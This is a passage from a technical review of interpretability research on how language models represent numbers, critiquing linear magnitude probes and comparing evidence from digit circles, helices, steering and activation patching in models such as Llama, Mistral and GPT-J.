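Researchers have since found similar structure in open models. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports features whose responses are strongest over a middle range of positions and don't follow a simple linear trend. In Llama 3.1 8B, Todd and colleagues found that the best linear probe for the character count, at layer 5, had an R² of 0.86. The average states for counts from 1 to 150 followed a helix in the first three principal components, which captured 96.8 percent of their variance. As the count increased, the states rotated in the plane of two components and rose almost steadily along the third.

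Todd and colleagues then trained the model to move its hidden states closer to an ideal helix, without training it on where to break lines. The average error in the position of line breaks fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. The sharper helix doesn't fully explain the improvement. An ideal helix fit the hidden states with an R² of 0.69 in the original model and 0.93 after helix training, but only 0.73 after ordinary training, which gave the lowest error. When they copied only the helix coordinates from the helix-trained model into the original one, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters.

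## How a high R² can arise without a magnitude representation

Linear magnitude probes have a near-perfect R² in many models, and researchers often conclude that the model represents magnitude along the probe's direction. The conclusion needs more than the score. It also needs three premises:

1. The fit holds for numbers that the probe has not seen.
2. Nothing that merely correlates with magnitude, such as the number of digits, explains the fit.
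3. The same direction works across notations, contexts and tasks.

A probe that fits only its training numbers may have memorised them. One that detects only the number of digits will still estimate size fairly well, and one fitted to a single sentence may have found a direction that works only in that sentence. The published probes mostly work on new numbers and recover more than the number of digits, but they often do badly when the notation or context changes. A probe's accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the direction. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a linear probe could recover a running count, yet moving the hidden state along the fitted direction almost never changed the answer.

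### Numbers the probe has not seen

Cacioli looked for a magnitude direction by fitting a ridge probe to predict a number's logarithm from its hidden state. The probe had only 26 numbers to fit, each hidden state had 4,096 entries, and R² was 1.0 at every layer.

The probe reaches that score because it has 4,097 adjustable values (the weights and the constant) and only 26 equations to satisfy. Unless the 26 states span fewer than 25 dimensions, infinitely many directions fit perfectly. A probe would fit just as well if the 26 numbers were shuffled among the states. The score is therefore no evidence that the model represents magnitude, and Cacioli acknowledges that it can't identify the best layer.

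As a check, Cacioli required the first principal component of the 26 states to correlate with the logarithm at above 0.80. This shows that the states vary with magnitude, but not that the probe's direction matches that component. With a weak penalty, ridge regression approaches the shortest weight vector that fits exactly. Its weight on each principal component is proportional to

r / s

where r is the component's correlation with the logarithm and s is the standard deviation of the states along it. Components with little variance can therefore get large weights. Suppose that the first component has a correlation of 0.80 and five times the standard deviation of each of the other 24. The probe's direction is then about 75° away from it. Most of the direction consists of minor components that correct the first one's errors on these particular numbers. (Cacioli's finding of logarithmic distances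 doesn't depend on this probe.)

Testing a probe on new numbers can reveal a fit that relies on memorisation. Zhu and colleagues tested their probes on new addition problems, but these can contain numbers that appeared in training. With about 800 training problems for each length, training covers practically every two-digit number, about 59 percent of three-digit numbers, 9 percent of four-digit numbers and hardly any longer ones. Overall, about 19 percent of the test numbers are repeats. For the first number in the problem, a repeat is an exact copy of a training example, because the text before it never changes and the model can't look ahead. The other 81 percent are new, so memorisation can't account for the high R², though it may slightly raise the share of accurate readings.

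Štefánik and colleagues avoided the problem by splitting the numbers themselves, so that no test number occurred in training.

### Control tasks

Researchers can also measure how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for probes that identify parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. In the real task, the probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can learn the tags only by memorising them word by word.

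Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

Even the linear probe got 71 percent of the random tags right. The neural network's slightly higher accuracy on the real task could come from its greater capacity to memorise. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

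*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that predicting random tags is a rather trivial task. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. The objection is weaker for numerals, since 570 has the same value in every sentence.

Random labels work as a control for words because most test words also occur in training. The control fails for numerals if every test number is new, because no probe can then predict the random labels, however much it can memorise. Kadlčík and colleagues tested on integers left out of the fit, which explains their zero accuracy on shuffled embeddings.

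A check that shuffles the data can't show which pattern a magnitude probe relies on. Shuffling might pair the number 7 with the embedding of 512, which breaks the link to the number of digits as well as to the value. A probe that used only the number of digits would also fail on shuffled data, so it would pass the check.

A better control for magnitude would shuffle values only among numbers of the same length. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this design for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed this control. On a scale where 0.5 is chance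 and 1 is perfect, the average advantage was 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### What the number of digits explains

A probe that returns only the average logarithm for each length has an R² of 0.990 if all lengths from 2 to 10 digits are equally common and numbers are evenly spread within each length. The appendix by Zhu and colleagues supports both assumptions. They generated 1,000 problems for each length, drew numbers of up to four digits from a list of all possible pairs, and sampled longer ones at random.

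Such a probe would rarely be accurate. It would output about 475 for every three-digit number, which is within 1 percent of the true value only for the 9 numbers from 471 to 479, or 1 percent of all three-digit numbers. The share is about the same for numbers of other lengths. The table shows how the two scores change if the probe also uses the leading digits.

| What the probe knows | R² | Readings within 1 percent |
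|---|---|---|
| Number of digits | 0.990 | 1% |
| Number of digits and first digit | 0.9998 | 11% |
| Number of digits and first two digits | 0.999998 | 84% |

Real probes fall between the first and last rows. Zhu and colleagues' middle-layer readings follow the true numbers within each length, but fewer than half are within 1 percent of the true value.

Yuchi and colleagues' synthetic data also have equal numbers of examples for each length from 2 to 9 digits, so length alone would give an R² of about 0.988 and a median relative error of about 58 percent. Their best probe for Mistral 7B had an R² above 0.998 and a median error of 2.3 percent. Repeated numbers can't explain this accuracy, because at least half of the readings were within 2.3 percent of the true value, but less than a quarter of the test numerals are likely to have appeared in training in the same notation.

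An R² calculated within each length would make such comparisons easier. The logarithms of all the numbers in this dataset have a variance of about 58.6, but the variance among numbers of the same length is only about 0.72. An overall R² of 0.998 therefore means that the R² within lengths is at least about 0.84. That minimum falls to about 0.2 for an overall R² of 0.99, and to about zero for 0.987, since the probe's errors could then be as large as those of a guess based only on length.

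As a control, Zhu and colleagues used a random number of the same length that never appeared in the prompt. A probe for this absent number can still use the length, so its R² could reach 0.990. The probes for the real inputs could then beat it by at most 0.01, so R² reveals little here. The difference in squared error can be much larger. Length alone leaves an average squared error of 0.72, while a probe with half of its readings within 1 percent would have one of about 0.00045.

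The second number in each problem always has the same length as the first, so a probe at the word "and" in "the sum of 4821 and" can predict the second number's length. That alone would give an R² of about 0.99 for a number the model has not yet received. Zhu and colleagues found that probes at positions before the second number did about as well as those for the random number, as expected if they used only length.

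Simple baselines can reveal this problem without extra training. *How Much is Left?* (2026) uses a linear probe to predict how many tokens a model has yet to write, and compares it with a constant guess at the median and with a countdown. It argues that raw error alone can't show that a probe finds anything beyond the typical lengths in the data. For magnitude, the equivalent baseline is to predict each number's logarithm as the average for numbers with the same digit count.

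When the numbers include negatives, their sign also correlates with their value. Davies and colleagues studied commercial embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They found that for positive and negative integers together, the first principal component represents the sign rather than the value. Yet its R² with the value was 0.69 to 0.84 for OpenAI's models and 0.73 to 0.83 for Voyage AI's. If the integers are evenly spread between −M and M, the sign alone gives an R² of 0.75, so these scores are about what one would expect from a component that encodes only the sign.

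### Letter strings

AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated their analysis on strings of random letters to test whether their number line could come from token length. The strings were about as long as the tokenized numbers and appeared in the same kind of prompt ("x=x"). PLS, the supervised method, requires a value for each string, so they assigned each letter a fixed random value and read the string as a number in base 26. Longer strings therefore usually have larger values.

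The table gives the rank correlations between the positions along the fitted direction and the true order.

| Model | Numbers, PLS | Letters, PLS | Numbers, PCA | Letters, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
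| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

With PLS, the order is stronger for numbers in only three of the six models, and the difference is small in two of those, although AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that it is consistently stronger for numbers. A supervised direction can evidently put meaningless strings in nearly the right order.

Length alone is enough to produce such correlations. If the strings fall into m equally large groups by length, and a probe orders the groups correctly but the strings within each group at random, the rank correlation is

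1 − 1/m²

This is 0.89 for three groups and 0.94 for four. The numbers were also grouped around powers of ten, so a rank correlation of 0.93 is no evidence that the model orders the numbers within a group.

AlQuabeh and colleagues also point out that PLS had a higher R² for numbers (0.67 to 0.81) than for letters (0.44 to 0.63). Much of that gap could come from how the target values are distributed. All the numbers in a group such as 981 to 1,020 have almost the same value, so the group explains nearly all the variance. Random strings of the same length have very different values, so length explains only about 70 percent of the variance. A probe that read length equally well for both would still have a higher R² for numbers.

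The PCA results are better evidence that models represent numbers differently from letters. In Llama 2 7B, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, the first component orders numbers far better than letters. In Mistral and Pythia the difference is small, and in Llama 3.1 8B the first component orders letters better. Even a large difference may only mean that a model represents the length of a numeral more strongly than the length of a meaningless string. That would be unsurprising, since a numeral's length is a good indicator of its value.

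### Jumps at 10 and 100

If hidden states followed only the logarithm, the step from 99 to 100 would be slightly shorter than the step from 98 to 99, with no jump at 100. Cacioli's *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* looked for jumps at boundaries such as 100 in six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters.

Cacioli measured the distances between the hidden states for the integers from 4 to 20, and for 13 numbers from 70 to 130. One formula predicted each distance from the difference in logarithms. Another added a fixed amount whenever the two numbers had different numbers of digits:

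d = |log x − log y| + 1 if x and y differ in length

Adding the jump to the formula improved its match to the order of the distances at every main layer of every model. In a regression on numbers around 10, the boundary explained 5 to 27 percent of the variance in the distances beyond what the logarithm explained, depending on the model. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step between other neighbouring numbers.

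The jump was much larger at 100. The rank correlation between the logarithm alone and the distances was only 0.14 to 0.44 at each model's best layer, and adding the boundary raised it to between 0.32 and 0.68. The numbers from 70 to 130 span less than a factor of two, so their logarithms vary little. In Cacioli's other study, which covered 1 to 1,000, the logarithm explained far more of the distances than digit count did. How much digit count matters therefore depends on the range of numbers.

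Several controls suggest that the jump comes from the written form. Cacioli found no comparable jump at 15 or 150, where the number of digits doesn't change, or at about 22°C, where temperatures go from cold to hot. Cacioli also gave the models an order for 17 made-up words, such as "glorp" and "blicket". The hidden states then followed that order, but the jump at an arbitrary boundary was about 2 to 16 times smaller than at 10.

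Llama 3 also shows the jumps, although it has a single token for every integer in these tests. Token count therefore can't explain the jumps in Llama 3, but digit count still could, because a model can learn which tokens stand for longer numerals.

A magnitude probe could exploit jumps in digit count even over a narrow range. Among the 13 multiples of 5 from 70 to 130, digit count alone explains about 75 percent of the variance in the logarithm. Testing on new numbers from the same range would not reveal the problem, because digit count would still separate the smaller numbers from the larger ones. Fitting the probe to numbers below 100 and testing it on those above would be more informative, as would comparing its readings for 98, 99 and 100.

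### Transfer across notations

If a direction represents the value of a number, a probe fitted to numerals like 570 should also work on numerals like 5.7 × 10². Yuchi and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B. A probe fitted to ordinary notation had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one fitted to scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary notation. Given the spread of the numbers they used, these scores correspond to root-mean-square errors of about a factor of 34 and a factor of 75, respectively.

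The low scores could have several causes. R² penalises constant errors, so if every reading were off by a factor of 34 in the same direction, R² would be 0.56 even if the probe put every number in the right order. A rank correlation would help distinguish this shift from a real difference in direction. The choice of layer may also matter, because Yuchi and colleagues found that the best probes for scientific notation were near the top of the model. A probe from an earlier layer may read states in which the model hasn't yet combined the exponent with the other digits.

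The probe fitted to both notations succeeds, so a single direction can work for both. Yuchi and colleagues say probes fitted to one notation are underdetermined. Many directions fit that notation, and nothing in the fitting procedure favors one that also works for the other.

But a direction that works for both notations need not be a shared representation of magnitude. Suppose that the model represents the logarithm x of a number along a direction u for ordinary notation and along a different direction v, at right angles to u, for scientific notation. Apart from constants, the hidden states are

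- ordinary notation: h = x·u
- scientific notation: h = x·v

Suppose a model represents magnitude x as xu in ordinary notation and xv in scientific notation, where u and v are orthogonal unit vectors. A probe with w = u + v then reads x correctly in both notations, even though they share no magnitude direction. A probe fitted only to ordinary notation would have w = u and give the same output for every number in scientific notation, so its R² there would be zero or less. The actual scores of 0.56 and 0.34 suggest that the two representations partly overlap.

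A third notation would provide a stronger test. If a probe fitted to 570 and 5.7 × 10² also worked on "five hundred and seventy", a sum of two separate directions would be a much less likely explanation. Levy and Geva's circular probes partly passed a test of this kind on number words. But those probes decode digits, and one can also estimate magnitude from digit circles. So even a direction that works in every notation might be a weighted sum of digits rather than a separate representation of size.

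Units are a harder case because the same quantity can be written with different numbers. In the models that Cacioli tested for Weber's law, equal quantities in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", had less similar hidden states than different quantities in the same unit. Yet the distances between durations were compressed in much the same way as those between plain numbers. So hidden states can have a regular scale that depends on how the quantity is written.

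### Transfer across contexts and tasks

The strongest evidence on context comes from the sinusoidal probes of Štefánik and colleagues rather than from magnitude probes. Their probes transferred from ordinary text to arithmetic prompts, but did not transfer from arithmetic prompts to ordinary text.

The asymmetry suggests that the model represents numbers in a way that is stable across contexts, but that a probe fitted to a template may not find this representation. Almost nothing in a template changes except the numbers, so the probe can use any feature that varies with them. In ordinary text, some of those features also vary with the topic and the surrounding words, which makes the probe's readings unreliable. A probe fitted to varied text has to use features that vary with the number in every context. Most magnitude probes with a near-perfect R² were fitted to templates, and nobody in this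 literature has shown that any of these probes works on ordinary text without refitting.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, asked what stays the same when a model uses a number for different tasks. For the numbers 1 to 9, they wrote sentences involving counting, comparison, arithmetic, order, or properties such as being odd, including "I have a total of 3 apples" and "The number after two is three". They took the hidden states three quarters of the way through the layers of several models, including Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics.

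For each pair of tasks, they measured how much of one task's variance was captured by the other task's principal components. In Qwen2.5-Math the share was usually below 0.2. The highest values, 0.36 to 0.42, were for naming the next number and naming the previous one. The states for different tasks therefore vary mostly along different directions.

The arrangement of the nine numbers was much more stable. When Hu and colleagues rotated, shifted and scaled one task's arrangement to match another's, the average mismatch was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers. They also looked for the weighted sums of each task's components that correlate most strongly between tasks. These correlations were typically 0.80 to 0.90, which they take to mean that a linear map can convert most tasks' representations into one another. On this account, the relations between numbers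 carry over from task to task, although the directions mostly differ.

The high correlations may be partly due to the small sample. Five sentences for each of nine numbers give only 45 states per task and format. Even two unrelated sets of 45 states would have a root-mean-square correlation of about 0.67 if each were reduced to 20 components. Hu and colleagues kept enough components to explain 95 percent of the variance but don't say how many that was, and they give no shuffled baseline for these correlations. The low mismatch after rotation is better evidence for a common arrangement, because they compared it with shuffled numbers.

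A magnitude probe might still work on a new task despite the low overlap, because a direction can account for little of the variance and still order the numbers perfectly. The shared fifth of the variance could therefore contain all the information about size. Hu and colleagues fitted a magnitude direction within some tasks. In the sentences about odd and even numbers, it was at 88.8° to the direction that separates odd from even, so the probe could measure size there with almost no interference from parity. They didn't test whether a magnitude direction fitted to one task also works on another, which would show directly whether the tasks share it.

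## Whether models use the magnitude direction, the circles or both

Suppose a model is processing "570 + 0 =" and a researcher moves the hidden state at 570 up the magnitude direction, at right angles to the digit circles, until a magnitude probe returns about 800. The circular probes still return 5, 7 and 0. What should the model answer?

The answer should be about 800 if the later layers use only the magnitude direction, and 570 if they use only the circles. If they use both, the answer might be a number such as 770, which is close to 800 and keeps the last two digits of 570. The answer could also depend on the task, so that the model still copies the number as 570 but judges it to be larger than 700.

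No published study seems to have run this exact test, but several have changed the direction or the circles and recorded the models' answers. In most of the models tested, exact addition seems to depend mainly on digits and periodic features. The magnitude direction also affects answers, but only loosely.

### Steering and activation patching

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to a hidden state during a run:

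h′ = h + α·d

Here d has length 1, and α sets how far the hidden state moves along d. If the answer changes as predicted, moving the hidden state along d is enough to change the answer. That doesn't prove that the model normally relies on d, because a large move can create a hidden state that no input would produce.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steers models from one language to another, measures each push in units of the average distance between the two languages. It also repeats the push in random directions with the same length, to check whether any push of that size would have the same effect. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with d, so pushing along it barely changes the probe's reading. This control is lenient, though, because most random directions may have little effect on later layers. A stricter control would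 use another direction along which real hidden states vary just as much.

Steering along a fitted magnitude direction can also change the digits encoded on the circles. Suppose a model represents the numbers from 0 to 999 only by three circles of equal size, one for each digit. The direction that best fits the value points towards the digit 7 in each circle's plane, and its component is 100 times as large in the hundreds plane as in the units plane. A strong push along this direction would turn the hundreds digit into 7 and hardly affect the units digit. It would raise every number below 700, or 70 percent of the numbers, although the model has no number line. A strong push the other way would turn the hundreds digit into 2 and lower 70 percent of the numbers. Raising and lowering answers by steering is therefore not enough to establish that a model uses a number line.

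Activation patching copies values from one run into another. If a researcher copies a whole hidden state and the answer changes, that state contains information the answer depends on. But the whole state includes both the line and the circles. To separate them, the researcher can copy only the part that lies in a chosen subspace:

h′ = h + R(Rᵀh* − Rᵀh)

Here h* is the state from the other run, and the columns of R form an orthonormal basis for the subspace. One can also insert an approximation, such as a fitted helix, and measure how much of the original effect remains. The inserted values are more realistic than those from an arbitrary push, but the combination of old and new parts may still never occur naturally.

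### Pushing the answer up

Zhu and colleagues steered Mistral 7B on four-digit additions by adding the direction from the probe for the model's own answer, with α = 2, to six consecutive layers at every generated token. When they steered layers 14 to 19, the model's answer was larger than its unsteered answer in 73 percent of 1,000 problems, far more often than when they added a vector along the hidden state itself.

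The effect of steering depended heavily on which layers were steered. When asked to add 2936 and 3519, the model normally gives the correct answer, 6455. Steering layers 14 to 19 changed the answer to 12515, steering layers 25 to 30 left it at 6455, and steering layers 0 to 5 produced gibberish. Steering in the negative direction showed a similar pattern across layers.

The success criterion is lenient because it counts any larger answer, so 6456 would have counted as much as 12515. If steering had replaced each answer with a random one, about half of the new answers would have been larger.

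Zhu and colleagues also tried to steer the model to exact values. They added just enough of the direction to change the probe's output to a chosen new number, but the model kept giving its original answer. They suggest that moving the hidden state in a straight line may take it out of the region the model normally uses, and that rotating it might work better. Adding the direction can therefore change the answer, but the probe's scale doesn't predict by how much.

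Cacioli steered Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct on comparisons of two numbers. The planned test used numbers written in digits, which the models already compared with at least 97 percent accuracy, and it failed to meet its criterion for success. A follow-up test used expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5 of Llama, pushes along the magnitude direction changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, 4.1 times as much as random pushes. At layer 23, where the distances between numbers followed the logarithm most closely, the ratio was only 1.2. (The paper gives the change there as 0.1 points in one place and 1.1 in another.)

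In Mistral, the ratio fell only from 2.9 at layer 13 to 2.3 at layer 22, so the contrast between early and late layers comes mostly from Llama. The direction is uncertain because Cacioli fitted it to only 26 numbers, and a better one might have had a larger effect. Cacioli adds that late layers may use magnitude in a nonlinear way or spread it over several subspaces, which a push along one line would not reveal.

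The timing of the calculation may explain the weak effect in late layers. Zhu and colleagues patched whole hidden states in Mistral. Before layer 14, replacing the states at the number tokens changed the answer greatly, while replacing the state at the last token did little. After layer 20, the reverse was true, apparently because the model had already moved the information it needed to the last token. A number's hidden state can still have a very regular geometry in these later layers, even though changing it has little effect on the answer.

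### Birth years and other properties

Two studies steered facts that the model recalls, rather than numerals in the prompt. Heinzerling and Inui asked Llama 2 13B questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and shifted the hidden states at tokens around the person's name along directions found with partial least squares. They applied the shifts to five neighbouring layers at once, covering the full range of positions in their training data.

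Without steering, the model correctly gave Popper's birth year as 1902. Increasingly strong pushes along one direction changed the answer to 1929, 1932 and then 1941. Pushes the other way changed it to 1887, 1882, 1619 and then 1815. Across 100 people, the rank correlation between the size of the push and the stated year was 0.84. The correlation was 0.88 for elevations, but only 0.65 for populations and 0.55 for longitudes.

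A rank correlation measures only order, so it can be high even when the numbers are absurd. The model normally gives the population of the German town of Zittau as 40,000. The smallest upward push raised its answer to 10 million, and larger ones raised it to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, yet the rank correlation was 0.98. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the jumps are related to tokenization and to numbers that are common in text, such as the populations of China and the world.

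The directions also affected properties other than the intended one. Pushing along the birth-year direction changed the stated year of death, with a rank correlation of 0.68. This effect may be partly legitimate, since people born later usually die later. But averaged over all properties in Llama 2 7B, the correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others. The gap was wider in the 13-billion-parameter model, where the correlations were 0.85 and 0.58. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may represent how small or large a quantity is in a subspace shared across properties, then convert that into a specific number depending on the context.

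In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) tested whether such directions also matter for comparisons. They asked Llama 3 8B yes-or-no questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" and steered the hidden state at the second name. For years of birth and death, this changed the answer clearly more often than random steering did. The effect was limited to about the first half of the layers. In Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which they tested on birth years, it disappeared around layer 16.

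The measure counts a change from "yes" to "no" the same as one from "no" to "yes", even when a push that moves Messi's birth year later should only turn "no" into "yes". Before steering, even with the best prompt, the model answered only about 75 percent of the questions on birth and death years correctly and 56 percent of those on latitude. On latitude, steering had little advantage over random pushes. The results show that the direction affects comparisons, but they don't show that the model compares two positions along it.

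### Changing one digit

Zhu and colleagues also patched individual digits. They gave Mistral the question "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?" and replaced its layer-8 hidden states with those from a run in which the first number was 9999.

| Digit replaced | Answer | Matches the sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6912 | 5678 + 1234 |
| 5 | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 |
| 6 | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 |
| 7 | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 |
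| 8 | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 |

The second row of changed digits is the most informative about magnitude. At the 6, a probe can recover the value of the number so far, 56. At the same position in the other run, that value is 99. If the model used this running value, the answer should have been 9978 + 1234 = 11212. Instead, the model answered as if only the 6 had become a 9.

This is good evidence that Mistral adds the numbers digit by digit and doesn't use the running magnitude at those tokens, just as it doesn't use the copies of the number at ordinary words. The evidence doesn't show that the digits lie on circles. Having a separate token for each digit may also make digit-by-digit addition especially natural.

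Levy and Geva tested the circles directly in Llama 3 8B, where every number up to 999 is a single token. They gave it problems such as "375 + 0 =", which it normally answers with the number itself. At layer 3, they reversed the part of the hidden state that lies in one digit's circle. This reversal is half a turn around the circle, which changes the digit by 5, so reversing the tens digit of 375 should give 325.

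| Digit reversed | Exact target | Close to the target | Close by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% | 19% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% | 2% |
| Units | 15% | 50% | 0.3% |

An answer is close if it is within 100 of the target when the hundreds digit is reversed, within 10 for the tens digit and within 1 for the units digit. The last column shows how often a random number from 0 to 999 would be that close. Compared with chance, the results for the tens and units are much more impressive than the result for the hundreds.

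About 35 percent of the edits to the units digit missed the target by exactly one, possibly because a separate component with period 2 also distinguishes odd numbers from even ones. Changing a digit by 5 turns an odd number into an even one, but the edit should leave that component largely unchanged. For 375, the circle would then indicate 370 while the other component still indicated an odd number, which could lead the model to answer 369 or 371. All of the answers that missed by one have the same parity as the original number, but small errors in the angle could also produce them. An experiment would have to change both components to tell these explanations apart.

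Levy and Geva compared the circular edit with a linear edit along the magnitude direction, meant to produce a specific number. The linear edit produced the exact target less than 1 percent of the time. But a magnitude direction is too imprecise to specify an exact number, so requiring an exact match puts the linear edit at a disadvantage. Levy and Geva don't report how often it came close.

Levy and Geva also gave the circular edit an advantage by multiplying the reversed component by 19, the largest factor they found at which the model still answered with a number. They reasoned that a model with several representations of a number might give more weight to the enlarged one. If the circle were the model's only source for the digit, an unscaled edit should have been enough to change it.

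### Replacing the state with a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark patched fitted approximations of hidden states into GPT-J. For each problem a + b, they ran the model on a different problem, a′ + b, and replaced its hidden state at a′ with a fitted state for a. They then measured how much the logit of the answer to a + b increased. A logit is the model's score for a token before it converts the scores into probabilities.

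For each kind of replacement, the table shows the average increase at the layer where it worked best. Every replacement except the full hidden state and the circles uses nine components or functions. The circles are the helix without its linear term, and the polynomial uses the first nine powers of a.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial | Principal components | Full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
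| a + b | 7.21 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 6.13 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 6.16 | 7.45 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 6.65 | 7.86 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 4.77 | 6.70 |

For addition, the helix achieved 86 percent of the full state's effect, the circles alone 82 percent and the polynomial 37 percent. The polynomial varies smoothly with the number's size and can use more than one direction, so it is a more generous test of whether smooth size information is enough than a single magnitude direction would be. Removing the helix's dimensions harmed addition about as much as removing the whole hidden state. GPT-J therefore depends heavily on periodic features when it adds.

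Removing the linear term leaves the circle with a period of 100, which carries much of the same information, so GPT-J may still use size despite the small gap between the helix and the circles.

The balance between the polynomial and the circles is different for division and multiplication. When GPT-J divides by 5 and rounds down, the polynomial does as well as the helix and better than the circles. This makes sense because the exact last digit matters less when all whole numbers from 55 to 59 have the same answer. For multiplication by 1.5, the polynomial and the circles do almost equally well. The helix does worse than the principal components on these two tasks and on solving for x.

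The remainder task shows a weakness in the measure. A smooth polynomial can hardly distinguish odd numbers from even ones, yet it scored 0.88 out of a possible 0.98. Evidently the right answer's logit can rise even when the inserted state lacks the necessary information, perhaps because inserting it also raises the wrong answer's logit. The percentages for addition therefore don't measure the share of problems the model solved.

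Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that GPT-J uses circles because a line isn't precise enough. They fitted a line to its hidden states, with an R² of 0.997, and added pairs of numbers along it. For answers below 100, this gave the correct sum less than 20 percent of the time, while GPT-J itself was correct more than 80 percent of the time. That R² implies errors with a standard deviation of about 1.6. If the errors are normal and independent, the sum of two readings would round to the correct answer about 18 percent of the time.

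### Circles in other tasks and models

A probe can find a circle that the model doesn't use in a calculation. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied questions such as "What is six months after August?" in Llama 3.1 8B. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, even though it arranges the months around a circle with a period of 12 and could in principle find the answer by moving six steps around that circle.

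The addition takes place around layer 18 at the last token of the prompt. Probes couldn't reliably find a circle of months there until layers 22 to 25, but they did find circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary addition. Feucht and colleagues fitted these probes to plain sums and used them to steer the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. For example, turning the circles from 7 to 6 for "What is four months after March?" should change the answer from July to June. The answers shifted towards the chosen targets in all of these tasks. Because the probes were not fitted to questions about the calendar, a quirk of the training prompts is unlikely to explain the result.

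In a patching experiment, Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, and the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. If such answers count as correct, the model gave the expected sum in more than 60 percent of cases. They suggest that the model may not represent the hundreds digit in questions about months, which never require it. The circles they tested fit this explanation because their periods all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same angles. A strong magnitude signal in the copied part would have distinguished the two numbers.

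As in the digit experiment on Llama 3 8B, the steering needed enlarged circles. Feucht and colleagues made them ten times larger and infer that these features alone may not fully override the model's later calculations.

The importance of the circles also varies between models. Juan and colleagues took the subspace that controls a model's arithmetic answers and kept only the 11 directions that best matched periodic features. These directions recovered 84 percent of the subspace's effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23 percent in Gemma 4 12B. They conclude that Gemma spreads the number over more dimensions. Tokenization may contribute, since Gemma writes two-digit answers one digit at a time, while Llama writes each as a single token. So the evidence for circles in Llama and GPT-J may not apply to newer models.

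### Correcting wrong answers

Štefánik and colleagues used periodic features to correct mistakes in multiplication and division. For each number y from 0 to 999, they constructed a vector e that their sinusoidal probe would read as y. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, they mixed the vector for the right answer into the hidden state:

h′ = α·h + (1 − α)·e

At best, this corrected 30 percent of multiplication errors and 42 percent of division errors. The researchers supplied the right answer through e, so the models didn't find it themselves. The experiment therefore tests whether later layers can use a number in this form.

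The figures are also the highest that Štefánik and colleagues found across three models and several layers, using the best α for each layer, operation and probe. At least 58 percent of the errors remained in every case. They compared two kinds of sinusoidal probe but no magnitude probe, so the results don't show whether a vector built from a magnitude direction would have corrected fewer errors.

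### Comparing the evidence

The success rates of 73 percent for the magnitude direction and 10 to 15 percent for the digit circles aren't directly comparable, because the magnitude edits only had to make the answer larger, while the digit edits had to produce an exact target. A random replacement might be larger than the original answer half the time, but it would match the target only one time in 1,000. The digit edits therefore did 100 to 150 times as well as chance, and the magnitude edits did at most about one and a half times as well.

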